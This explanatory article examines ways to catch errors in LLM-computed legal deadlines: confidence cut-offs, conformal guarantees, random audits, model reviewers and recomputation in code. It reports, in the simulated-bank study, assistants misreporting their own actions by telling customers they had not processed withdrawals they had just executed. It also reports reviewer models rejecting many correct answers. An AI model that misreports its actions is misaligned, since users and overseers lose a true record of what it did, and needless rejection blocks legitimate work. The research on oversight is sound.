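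Outdated law can have a similar effect. In the first quarter of 2026, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* tested three consumer chatbots on 60 short cases on Indian contract law. Ten of the cases mostly concerned a 2018 amendment on specific performance, a court order to carry out a contract instead of paying damages. Courts used to have discretion over such orders, but the amendment made them the default. For each case, each chatbot gave a verdict, cited a legal authority and rated its confidence from 1 to 10.

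The study's main measure is the high-confidence error rate, the share of all cases in which the verdict was wrong and the confidence was 9 or higher. The last column of this table gives the lowest selective risk that a cut-off at 9 could have achieved, assuming that every right answer also scored at least 9.

| System | Right | Wrong | Wrong with confidence of 9 or higher | High-confidence error rate | Lowest possible selective risk |
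|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 53 | 7 | 4 | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| Perplexity (Sonar) | 46 | 14 | 9 | 15.0% | 16.4% |
| Meta AI | 41 | 19 | 19 | 31.7% | 31.7% |

All 19 of Meta AI's errors would have passed the cut-off. Any answers referred would have been correct, so the error rate among accepted answers would have stayed at 31.7% or risen. The three systems each got between five and seven of the ten cases in the amendment group right, despite average confidence of 8.8 to 9.4.

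One of those cases concerned whether the amendment applied to contracts made before it. India's Supreme Court had ruled in 2022 that it did not, but recalled that judgment in 2024, which left the question unsettled. Meta AI treated the question as settled and gave its answer a confidence of 10. In another case, Perplexity invented a seven-day period for fixing a breach, where the law requires at least 30 days' written notice.

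The prompt probably raised these scores, because it told the chatbots to answer as a senior judge and give a definitive verdict. The cases tested knowledge of the law as well as its application, since the chatbots had to find or recall the statute themselves. The researchers suspect that the many older judgments outweighed the newer rule, but they couldn't test this without access to the systems' internal workings. If they are right, a model might misread an unusual clause in the same way because it has seen thousands of ordinary ones.

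### Checking whether confidence carries information

Before setting a cut-off, a company can check whether a model's confidence is worth thresholding. *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) adapts a method from personality questionnaires, which include checks for people who answer "true" to everything. Twenty models answered 452 two-option questions and, after each answer, chose whether to keep or withdraw it, in effect applying their own cut-offs.

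For a yes-or-no signal like this, the AUROC depends on just two shares:

$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + \text{share of right answers kept} - \text{share of errors kept})$$

Applied to Cacioli's counts, the formula gives these values for nine of the models:

| Model | Errors | Errors kept | Right answers withdrawn | AUROC | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47 | 40% | 19% | 0.70 | Valid |
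| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 61% | 13% | 0.63 | Valid |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32 | 72% | 3% | 0.62 | Valid |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28 | 86% | 3% | 0.56 | Valid |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 87 | 52% | 38% | 0.55 | Indeterminate |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22 | 91% | 3% | 0.53 | Indeterminate |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | 27 | 96% | 1% | 0.51 | Indeterminate |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 96% | 4% | 0.50 | Indeterminate |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 | Too few errors | 95% | Too few errors | Invalid |

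Fifteen of the 20 models were valid, meaning they withdrew wrong answers measurably more often than right ones. Even so, those 15 models kept between 40% and 90% of their errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro withdrew right and wrong answers at almost the same rate, so its withdrawals were no use for filtering out errors. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew nearly all of its answers.

These verdicts replace an earlier set. DeepSeek-R1 had declined to answer 71 questions, and the test software recorded each refusal as a confident wrong answer. As a result, Cacioli's *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* reported an AUROC of 0.031 for the model in April 2026, which would mean that its confidence was almost perfectly backwards. The corrected AUROC, which includes a second decision about whether to bet on the answer, averages 0.644 for the valid models and 0.532 for the indeterminate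 ones. DeepSeek-R1's is 0.319, but that figure is very uncertain because it is based on only six errors. A business could easily make the same mistake if its software fills in missing confidence values with a default.

The form of the question mattered here too. When 33 models rated their confidence in multiple-choice answers from 0 to 100, AUROCs ranged from 0.498 to 0.806. DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.769, although its choices to keep or withdraw answers had been useless as a filter. Results also depended on the cut-off. At 50, 24 of the 33 models failed the screen because they rated almost all their answers above 50, while at 90 and 95 all but four or five passed. Cacioli therefore recommends running the screen with the same prompt, task and cut-off that the company will use.

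### What a statistical guarantee promises

Some systems choose the cut-off by a method that comes with a mathematical guarantee. The best-known family is called conformal, and the version for error rates is conformal risk control. It starts from $n$ past cases with known answers and a model that no longer changes. For each possible cut-off, someone counts the wrong answers that the system would have accepted, $k(\tau)$. The system then uses the lowest cut-off that satisfies

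$$\frac{k(\tau) + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

The guarantee is that a new case has a probability of at most $\alpha$ of being both accepted and wrong. It holds regardless of how good the confidence score is, as long as the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, which roughly means that it comes from the same mix of cases.

In the thousand-deadline example, a cut-off of 0.9 gives $(64+1)/1001$, or just under 6.5%, so it qualifies for a guarantee of 6.5%, even though 54 of the 64 accepted errors come from wrong rules. The method counts errors regardless of cause, so it can't limit any one type.

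The guarantee also counts errors as a share of all cases, including the referred ones. In *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, Chen and Li (2026) distinguish this share from selective risk, the error rate among submitted answers, and their results show how much the two can differ. They set a limit of 6.5% on the share of all problems answered wrongly, for a version of Qwen3-8B on hard mathematics problems. With the tighter of two caps on output length, the system submitted wrong answers to 5.8% of the problems, which was within the limit. But it submitted answers to only about 22% of the problems, so roughly a quarter of its submitted answers were wrong.

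Other methods do limit selective risk. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, aimed for an error rate of at most 10% among accepted answers, with 95% certainty. On school science questions, a single cut-off kept Qwen3-4B's average selective risk at 7.0%. But when the mix of easy and hard questions changed, selective risk under a single cut-off exceeded 10% in up to 47% of trials.

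Their remedy is to calibrate a cut-off for each group of questions as well as for the whole. With groups based on difficulty, no trial broke the limit for Qwen3-4B, but the share of questions answered fell from 85% to 48%. Each group also needs enough labeled cases. If a group's $n$ accepted cases contain no errors at all, the upper limit on its error rate, at 95% certainty, is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

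This first drops below 10% at 29 cases, which a clause that appears in a single contract will never have. Checking several groups at once requires more cases.

A more basic obstacle to using such groups against wrong rules is that the system must assign each case to a group before anyone checks the answer. It can group together contracts that are in Portuguese or that define "business day" themselves, but it can't group together wrong-rule errors, because they haven't been identified until the answers are checked. Exact guarantees for every individual case are also impossible without assumptions about the underlying data, as Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*.

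Grouping by visible features is still worthwhile, because averages can hide large differences. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) compared GPT-6 Luna's answers across languages on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. When the system accepted the most confident half of the answers in each language, 8% of the accepted answers were wrong in English and 29% in Urdu.

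The averages are even less informative in a test with real dates. *DelistBench* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked five models with web search whether a formal decision to remove a company's shares from a stock exchange had been made by the end of 2020. If so, the model also had to give the announcement date and the reason. Companies' records contain several other plausible dates, including the last day of trading and the day the removal took effect, so a model can easily choose the wrong one.

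A formula predicted each answer's risk of error from the model's confidence and other signals, such as response time and the number of citations. The researchers used 300 records to set a cut-off at which at most 5% of the accepted answers were wrong, then applied it to 300 new records. The 5% limit mostly held, with error rates between 1.2% and 6.8%, though it wasn't formally guaranteed.

Nearly all the remaining errors were in records that needed a date. Across the five models, the system accepted 781 answers, of which 29 were wrong. Of those 29 errors, 28 were among the 49 accepted answers for records that needed a date and a reason. The system referred about 90% of the records of this type, so the score did reflect that they were risky, but more than half of the answers it accepted for them were wrong.

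Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tries to control types of error separately. In five models with up to 14 billion parameters, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well on ordinary questions. On questions from real users that rested on a false assumption, it was close to chance, with AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.58. The false-assumption case seems similar to a wrong-rule error, in which a model reasons fluently from an assumption that it never checks.

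Wagner gave each type of failure its own limit and added a second score, read from the model's internal activity. On a different set of unanswerable questions, Llama-3.1-8B could release 75% of its right answers within the two limits using both scores, compared with 31% using confidence alone. The test contained only 16 right answers, so these percentages are rough. Applying this approach to deadlines would require a second score that responds to wrong rules, and labeled wrong-rule errors to set its cut-off.

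Every guarantee also depends on the labels used to set it. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, studied models that turn questions into database queries. The usual test counts a query as right if it returns the same table as a reference query on one sample database. A query with a different meaning can return the same table by coincidence, just as a rule that ignores holidays gives the right deadlines in a month without holidays. A cut-off with a nominal risk of 10% had a risk of 20.0% for one model and 17.2% for another when two database experts judged the answers.

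### When thresholds work

Thresholds are effective when the model has low confidence in most of its wrong answers. Chen and Li scored each answer by the average improbability of its least probable tenth of tokens. With a tighter cap on length, their cut-off withheld about 81% of the wrong answers and 43% of the right ones. With a looser cap, it reduced wrong submissions from 41.8% of problems to 6.5%. On programming tasks, wrong submissions fell from 11.8% to 4.8%, and about 92% of submitted programs were correct.

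Slightly lower confidence can still help identify errors, but how much it helps depends on the model. When Cacioli kept only the most confident half of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers, the error rate fell from 7.1% to 3.1%. The same filter lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rate only from 5.3% to 5.0%, which wouldn't justify sending half the cases to a person.

A cut-off could therefore be a sensible filter for a deadline system whose errors are mostly slips, or whose choice of rule varies from run to run. The company would need to choose the cut-off using cases like those the system will handle, with correct dates taken from the contract. It would also need to test the confidence scores separately on wrong-rule errors.

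### Auditing the accepted answers

Reviewers see only the referred cases, so the errors they find may not be representative. At the cut-off of 0.9 in the invented example, they find 36 errors among 126 referrals, and only 6 of those errors are wrong rules. They would reasonably conclude that wrong rules cause a sixth of all errors, when the true share is 60%. If the company then rewrites its prompt to prevent slips, it will be addressing the less common kind of error.

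The remedy is to check a random sample of the accepted answers too. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, set out the general method. They divide all the answers into bands by confidence and audit a random sample from each. If band $j$ holds a share $\pi_j$ of all the answers, and a share $\hat\theta_j$ of its audited answers is right, the estimate of overall accuracy is

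$$\hat\theta = \sum_j \pi_j\,\hat\theta_j$$

This works even if the confidence scores aren't calibrated, since they only sort the answers into bands. Choi and colleagues simulated thousands of audits of GPT-5.5, which got 80.5% of a set of academic questions right. With 200 checked answers, the estimate was typically off from the true figure by 2.5 percentage points if larger bands had larger samples. When every band had a sample of the same size, the typical error was 4.6 points, because too many checks went to bands with few answers.

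Suppose the company in the example audits 200 of its 874 accepted deadlines. It should find about 15 errors, around 12 of them from wrong rules, and its estimate of the 7.3% selective risk will have a standard error of about 1.6 points. Even with 50 checks, it would find at least one wrong-rule error about 96% of the time. Showing that such errors are rare takes more checks. By the formula for error-free groups, the company would need to check 299 answers and find no wrong rules to conclude, with 95% certainty, that fewer than 1% of accepted answers contain one.

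The auditor has to work from the contract, not just check the model's list of days. Because the model can apply the same wrong rule in many cases, finding one error can expose many others. The sample also needs to cover the whole year so that it includes notice periods that contain public holidays.

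## Asking a model to review the answer

A company can have a model review every answer before anyone acts on it, instead of relying on a confidence score. The reviewer receives the rule, the facts of the case and the proposed action, and either approves the action or blocks it with a reason. The reviewer may be a different model or the same model in a separate call. Unlike a confidence threshold, a reviewer that rereads the contract can catch a wrong date that the first model gave with full confidence.

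A review helps only if the reviewer gets right what the first model got wrong. Suppose the first model wrongly counts calendar days on 60 of 1,000 deadlines, and the reviewer, working alone, would also do so on 60. If the two sets of mistakes are unrelated, the reviewer repeats about 6% of the first model's errors, and three or four wrong dates get through. If both models get the same 60 wrong, all 60 get through. The reviewer is 94% accurate in both cases, so its accuracy doesn't show how many errors it will catch. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends measuring the overlap instead of assuming that a different model will make different mistakes.

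### A same-model reviewer in a simulated bank

The closest test to the deadline problem is in *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026), which uses a simulated retail bank with a language model as its customer service assistant. The assistant can look up records and take actions such as refunding a payment or canceling a loan. A forty-section manual sets out 11 families of rules, most of which paraphrase EU law. The date in the simulation is always 26 October 2026, and customers mention calendar dates, so the assistant has to work out how much time has passed.

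Huyut wrote 39 basic cases and ran each in two wordings, with and without pressure from an impatient customer, which makes 156. Four open-weight models of moderate size handled all of them, with reasoning switched off, in five set-ups:

- In the pipeline, the bank's software runs the lookups in advance, and the model returns a list of actions and a message to the customer.
- In the tool loop, the model calls one tool at a time and has the whole manual in its prompt.
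- In the search set-up, the same loop runs without the manual, and the model has to search for the relevant sections.
- In the memory set-up, the loop also includes eighty harmless entries of customer history.
- In the reviewer set-up, a separate call to the same model sees the manual and the conversation, and approves or blocks every message and every action that would change something. If it blocks one, the assistant receives the reason.

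That gives 3,120 episodes. Ordinary code scored them based on the executed actions and sent messages, counting violations (doing something forbidden) separately from wrongful refusals (failing to do something required).

The reviewer cut violations from 9.6% in the plain tool loop to 6.4%. It removed a violation in 24 episodes and added one in 4. Wrongful refusals stayed about the same, at 1.6% without the reviewer and 1.4% with it, although Huyut had predicted they would rise. The reviewer blocked something in 14.1% of episodes, and the set-up used about 1.8 times as many input tokens.

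The benefit varied a lot between models. The share of fully correct cases rose from 84.6% to 92.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 89.7% to 93.6% for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gained about one percentage point, and Gemma 4 31B stayed at 92.3%.

### Two date rules with different results

Most failures came from two rule families that depend on dates. One lets a customer withdraw from a consumer loan within 14 days, counting from the day after signing. The other requires the bank to refund unauthorized payments, except that after 13 months the assistant must block the card and pass the claim to a supervisor instead. The table gives the share of correct cases:

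| Rule family | Pipeline | Tool loop | Search | Memory | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan withdrawal, 14 days | 69% | 66.7% | 71% | 67% | 66.7% |
| Unauthorized payments, 13 months | 71% | 68.8% | 69% | 60% | 87.5% |

A score of 66.7% makes the withdrawal results look better than they were. Huyut lists test agreements signed 5, 13, 14, 15 and 30 days earlier, and a mortgage, signed 6 days earlier, that the assistant must never cancel. If these are all the withdrawal cases, half call for a refusal. Across the five set-ups, the assistants processed a forbidden withdrawal in 154 episodes, exactly the number of failures that the percentages imply. So they seem to have processed about two thirds of the withdrawals they should have refused, and adding a reviewer made no difference.

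Huyut suggests that the reviewer makes the same date error as the assistant. That is plausible, since both are the same model, but the scores aren't enough to confirm it because they combine the day count with the mortgage exclusion, which requires no counting. The totals could also be equal because the reviewer fixed some cases and spoiled others. The results don't include the reviewer's calculations, so it may have miscounted, accepted the assistant's count, or not counted at all.

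The improvement on unauthorized payments shows that a same-model reviewer can help with a rule that depends on a date, but not that the reviewer is better at counting. Comparing months and years is often enough to tell whether a payment is more than 13 months old, while telling 14 days from 15 requires an exact count. The 13-month rule also requires two further steps, so the reviewer could have raised the score by pointing out a missing one. The sample is also small. The percentages are consistent with 48 episodes per set-up, so the whole improvement would be nine episodes.

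A better test would be to ask the reviewer for the number of elapsed days before showing it the proposed action. Comparing that number with the assistant's would show whether the reviewer makes the same mistake independently or only after seeing the proposed action.

The fall in accuracy between an earlier pilot and the main study can't be attributed to calendar dates alone. In the pilot's 560 episodes, customers stated the number of days outright, and every set-up got between 97.3% and 100% of cases right. But Huyut changed several other things before the main study. The manual grew from 11 sections to 40, requests became more complicated, and customers got a second turn, which they used in the refusal cases to push for an exception. Still, seven of the 11 families stayed at 93% or higher in every set-up except search, so date calculations probably account for much of the fall, as the day-counting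 benchmarks would suggest.

### Messages that denied the action

A reviewer or auditor who reads only the conversation can mistake a violation for a correct refusal. In 26% of the 287 episodes with a violation, the assistant told the customer that it had not taken the action it had just taken. Typically, the assistant canceled a loan after the deadline, the customer asked for an exception, and the assistant replied that the deadline had passed and it could not process the withdrawal.

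Such denials accompanied 41% of violations in the pipeline, where the model writes its list of actions before its message. In several of these episodes, the model corrected its date calculation partway through the message, after it had already listed the withdrawal. These models could apparently get the date right once they wrote the calculation out.

The 26% is approximate. Two language models labeled the messages, and Huyut counted only cases where both found a denial. Huyut also labeled 100 episodes without seeing the models' labels and mostly agreed with them. The customer's second message was scripted as if the assistant had refused, which may have prompted some of the denials. Even so, anyone auditing accepted answers has to compare them with the log of executed actions.

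### Reviewers that reject too much

A reviewer can also fail by rejecting correct answers. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solve 100 olympiad mathematics problems once, then gave the same solutions to three reviewers. When a reviewer rejected a solution, Gemini received the criticism and tried again.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
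|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41 of 48 | 18 of 52 | 9 | 3 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 of 48 | 1 of 52 | 12 | 0 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 48 | 0 of 52 | 0 | 0 | 52% |

Gemini rejected 85% of its own wrong answers, so a model doesn't automatically approve its own mistakes. But it also rejected 35% of its right answers. After rejecting a right answer, Gemini usually gave the same one again, but all three times it changed the answer, the new one was wrong.

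If a deadline system sends every blocked answer to a person, that person has to check the right answers that were blocked as well as the wrong ones. If these rates carried over to the earlier example of 1,000 deadlines, 900 right and 100 wrong, a same-model reviewer would block about 85 wrong dates and 312 right ones. A reviewer like gpt-oss-20b would block about 56 wrong dates and only 17 right ones.

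Tanveer describes the experiment as a pilot, and the difference between 58% and 64% could be chance. The reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, which could easily leave out the step where a solver chose its method. Of gpt-oss-20b's reviews, 16% were unreadable and were counted as approvals, which lowers both of its rejection rates.

Why did the bank's reviewer not reject too much? One likely reason is that it had a written manual to compare each action with, while a mathematics problem comes with no list of requirements. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, got a similar result with larger models acting as airline agents. Their same-model reviewer reads the conversation and marks each requirement of the airline's policy as met or not met before it approves an action. The table shows how many tasks each model got right in all four attempts:

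| Model | Tasks calling for refusal (of 24), without and with reviewer | Tasks calling for action (of 26), without and with reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18, 24 | 5, 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23, 24 | 13, 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18, 24 | 6, 6 |

The reviewer needs the relevant facts as well as the policy. When Kang and colleagues removed the conversation from the input to a simpler version of the reviewer, GPT-5.4 failed all 104 attempts at tasks that called for action, because the reviewer could no longer check whether the customer had agreed to anything. A reviewer checking a deadline would have the same problem if it were given the clause but not the date of service.

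Written rules don't always prevent over-flagging, though. In *PROBE* (2026), a model judged whether software agents had broken any of four policies. It found violations in 77% of 207 instances, while two people found them in 20%. It missed only four real violations, but about three quarters of its flags were false alarms.

A loan-policy checker at Erste Bank in Austria has the same tendency. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to turn the bank's lending principles into 36 rules, then checked 11 real corporate loan applications against each rule. People had already found 13 policy exceptions in these applications, and the checker marked 11 of them correctly. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be from about 55% to 98%.

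One of the two misses was a reporting error. The model recognized the exception but marked the rule as satisfied because the application already mentioned it. The other was an input error. The application listed the conditions of a previous loan near the end, and the model couldn't tell whether they belonged to the old loan or the new one, so it didn't flag that the new loan had none.

Of the 396 rule checks, the model marked 290 as compliant, 41 as policy exceptions, 38 as non-compliant and 25 as lacking information, and referred two to a person. Voboril reviewed only selected findings with an expert, so the number of false alarms is unknown. The model found some real problems that people had overlooked, such as missing collateral. It may have helped that people wrote and first reviewed these applications, since a model's mistakes are probably more like another model's than a person's.

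### How often models share errors

Many models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% expected by chance. Across 349 models on a second set, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

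The cost of shared errors depends on how common the errors are and how strongly they go together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for this. If two models make an error at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, both make it at the rate

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

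The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. They tested 15 open-weight models on true and false statements, using probes to read each model's verdict. With one type of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 for two models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose slightly. The probes were wrong about a fifth of the time, so much of the overlap would have occurred without any correlation.

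Correlation matters more when errors are rare. Here is the formula applied to the 1,000 deadlines, with the first model counting calendar days on 60 of them:

| Reviewer | Reviewer's error rate | Correlation | Wrong dates that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 6% | 0 | 4 |
| Different family | 6% | 0.26 | 18 |
| Same family | 6% | 0.36 | 24 |
| Same family, more accurate | 3% | 0.36 | 16 |
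| Identical errors | 6% | 1 | 60 |

Choosing a reviewer from a different model family would stop 6 more wrong dates, and halving the reviewer's error rate would stop 8 more. Either way, far more errors would get through than if the models' errors were independent. The correlations come from factual statements and reviews, though, and no one appears to have measured them for deadlines.

Adding more reviewers gives diminishing returns. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. With $k$ judges and an average error correlation $\bar\phi$, the number of independent votes they are worth is

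$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges gave about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong when they all agreed. The questions came from a collection on which people often disagree, and an answer counted as right if it matched the majority of 100 people, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

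Mathematics leaves less room for such disagreement, but models still fail on the same problems. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that all 67 models in a pool from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, got the same 17 of 330 competition problems wrong. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted fewer than half as many such problems. Low correlation between pairs therefore doesn't rule out a small set of problems that every model gets wrong.

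Ambiguous instructions are one cause of such cases. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used coding agents to repeat a 1986 experiment in which programmers working separately from the same specification made many of the same mistakes. They ran 48 agent-written versions of the program on a million test inputs. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the versions failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. An unclear definition of "business day" could mislead models from different companies in the same way. Still, the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a majority vote of three.

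Some evidence is more encouraging. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared the mistakes that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 made when checking work against written criteria. Their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. These figures are hard to interpret without the error rates. If two models each got 20% of cases wrong, independently, both would be wrong on only about 11% of the cases that either got wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports much more overlap, with language models repeating nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of judge.

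Gorbett and colleagues also propose a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They show both models a statement and its opposite. If both models accept both statements, they share an error, because one of the statements must be false. For a deadline, the statements might be "the reply period ends on 28 December" and "the reply period does not end on 28 December". This could expose models that review carelessly, but it would miss a wrong rule that both models apply consistently. Two models that wrongly count calendar days would both accept the first statement and reject the second, so the test would find no contradiction.

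### Self-review and narrower questions

In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that language models often failed to improve their reasoning when asked to correct it without outside feedback, as *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) recounts. That result is now mostly of historical interest. Developers have since trained models to correct themselves, and *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) surveys the methods they used. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reported significant gains from self-correction, particularly on complex tasks.

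Many models now also check their work before they answer, which leaves fewer errors for a second check by the same model to catch. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found signs of such checking in 96% of Qwen3's solutions, compared with 1 to 2% for the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. In their tests of 37 models, self-review gave the smallest gains, and reviewers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions resembled the ones under review.

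Review also helped more on tasks where checking is easier than solving, such as Sudoku. Checking a deadline takes about as much work as calculating it.

A review by the same model and one by a different model may together find more errors than two reviews by the same model. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs and documents, apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a more capable reviewer rather than from combining different models. Song also couldn't verify that the records of the same-model reviews were unedited. Since the errors were planted, the same-model reviewer wasn't judging its own mistakes.

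Asking a model a more specific question may help more than changing the model. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) asked gpt-oss-120b to judge solutions to research-level mathematics problems. Its AUROC was 0.68 when it judged a whole solution and 0.90 when it judged whether one specific proposed error was real and serious.

They built a system around this difference, in which one step searches a solution for possible errors and another checks each of them. On Putnam competition problems, the system rejected 70% of invalid solutions while wrongly rejecting at most 5% of valid ones. Judging the whole solution several times and taking a vote rejected 38% of invalid solutions, and adding more votes eventually stopped helping.

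A deadline reviewer could work the same way. The company would ask whether the contract excludes any of the days counted, whether the count includes the day of service, and whether it starts from the date of receipt, instead of asking whether 28 December is correct. These questions direct the reviewer to the choices where applying the wrong rule would cause an error. A model that misunderstands the definition of a business day may still answer incorrectly, and the questions cover only errors that someone has anticipated. But using these questions separates reading the contract, which may need a model, from counting the days, which ordinary code can do.

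## Recomputing the answer in code

Counting business days takes about ten lines of code. Such code is a deterministic check, which means it always gives the same result for the same input. The Python function below takes five inputs: the anchor, the length of the period, the unit (business or calendar days), whether the anchor day counts, and the holiday calendar.

```python
from datetime import timedelta

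def deadline(anchor, period, unit, count_anchor, holidays):
    day = anchor if count_anchor else anchor + timedelta(days=1)
    counted = 0
    while True:
        working = day.weekday() < 5 and day not in holidays
        if unit == "calendar" or working:
            counted += 1
        if counted == period:
            return day
        day += timedelta(days=1)
```

The loop looks at one date at a time and adds one to the count if the date qualifies. When the count reaches the length of the period, the function returns that date. (Python numbers the days of the week from Monday, which is 0, so a value below 5 means Monday to Friday.)

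For the notice served on Friday 18 December 2026, the period is ten business days, the anchor day doesn't count, and the holidays are 25 December and 1 January. The loop starts on Saturday 19 December, checks 18 dates, skips six weekend days and two holidays, and returns Tuesday 5 January 2027. The company's software then compares this date with the model's and, if the two differ, holds the answer and shows both dates to a person.

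If the function is given the wrong unit, holiday calendar, first-day setting or anchor, it returns the same wrong date as a model that makes that mistake. The reference code behind *When 1+1 ≠ 2* has no holiday input, so a company that used it to check answers would approve 1 January and reject the correct date.

A mismatch doesn't show whether the model's answer or the function's is wrong. If someone enters 24 December as a holiday by mistake, the function returns 6 January and flags the model's correct answer, 5 January.

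### Partial and full checks

A partial check tests only some property that every right answer must have, such as falling on a working day. The working-day check needs only the holiday calendar. It rejects 1 January but accepts 28 December and 4 January, both Mondays. For a ten-day period, it catches the mistake of counting calendar days mainly when the notice arrives on a Wednesday or Thursday, because ten days later is a Saturday or Sunday.

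Another partial check is to find the earliest possible deadline. Ten business days from a weekday always span at least 14 calendar days, so the deadline for this notice can't be before 1 January. That rules out 28 December, as well as 31 December, which results from counting from the date on the letter. But 4 January still passes both checks, and errors of a single day are hard to catch without doing the whole count.

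A full check recomputes the date, and the errors it catches depend on where its inputs come from. The software could prompt the model for its inputs and run the function on those, or it could use inputs a person has verified against the contract.

| Model's error | Model's date | Working-day check | Recomputed from the model's inputs | Recomputed from verified inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts calendar days | 28 Dec | Passes | Passes | Caught |
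| Starts from the letter's date | 31 Dec | Passes | Passes | Caught |
| Ignores holidays | 1 Jan | Caught | Passes | Caught |
| Counts the day of service | 4 Jan | Passes | Passes | Caught |
| Skips 29 December | 6 Jan | Passes | Caught | Caught |
| Lists the days correctly but reports 4 January | 4 Jan | Passes | Caught | Caught |

Recomputing the answer from the model's own inputs catches slips and misreporting, but it misses every wrong rule and wrong anchor because the code repeats the model's mistake.

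Verifying the inputs takes time, but most need checking only once per contract. The anchor date changes with every notice, and a delivery record is a better source for it than the letter. Subtracting the right dates would also have given the correct day count for the 14-day withdrawal rule in Huyut's simulated bank, where adding a reviewer that used the same model made no difference.

### Counting days and applying time limits

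Strong models already count calendar days well, so exact arithmetic alone may not prevent many of their errors. In *LexKairos*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested models on Chinese court cases. In one task, the models had to count the calendar days between two events in a case. In another, they had to decide whether a fixed statutory period had ended a legal right.

| Model | Day count, without and with reasoning | Time limit, without and with reasoning |
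|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.2%, 98.0% | 59.4%, 69.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.8%, 98.6% | 77.2%, 74.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0%, 98.2% | 62.8%, 64.4% |

With reasoning on, all three models counted days almost perfectly, but none got more than 75% of the time-limit questions right. Gemini's day counts improved by 27 points while its time-limit answers got slightly worse.

The time-limit task had only 180 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. The models also seem to have needed to recall the statutory periods from memory, so some errors may come from gaps in knowledge. Still, better arithmetic clearly didn't lead to better legal answers.

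### Deadlines in tribunal judgments

*Time as Structure*, by researchers at Leiden University, contains the fullest test of dividing the work between a model and code. The researchers used six judgments of the UK Employment Appeal Tribunal from 2025 and 2026, which made seven test cases because one judgment involved two statutes. Each case depended on whether someone had brought a claim in time.

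The basic period was three months "beginning with" an event such as a dismissal, which in UK practice means three calendar months less one day. The clock stops while the parties try conciliation through ACAS, a public body, and the claimant has at least one month after conciliation ends to file a claim. If an employer dismisses someone on 10 March, the basic deadline is 9 June. If the employee contacts ACAS on 1 May and receives a certificate on 29 May, the clock stops for 28 days and the deadline moves to 7 July.

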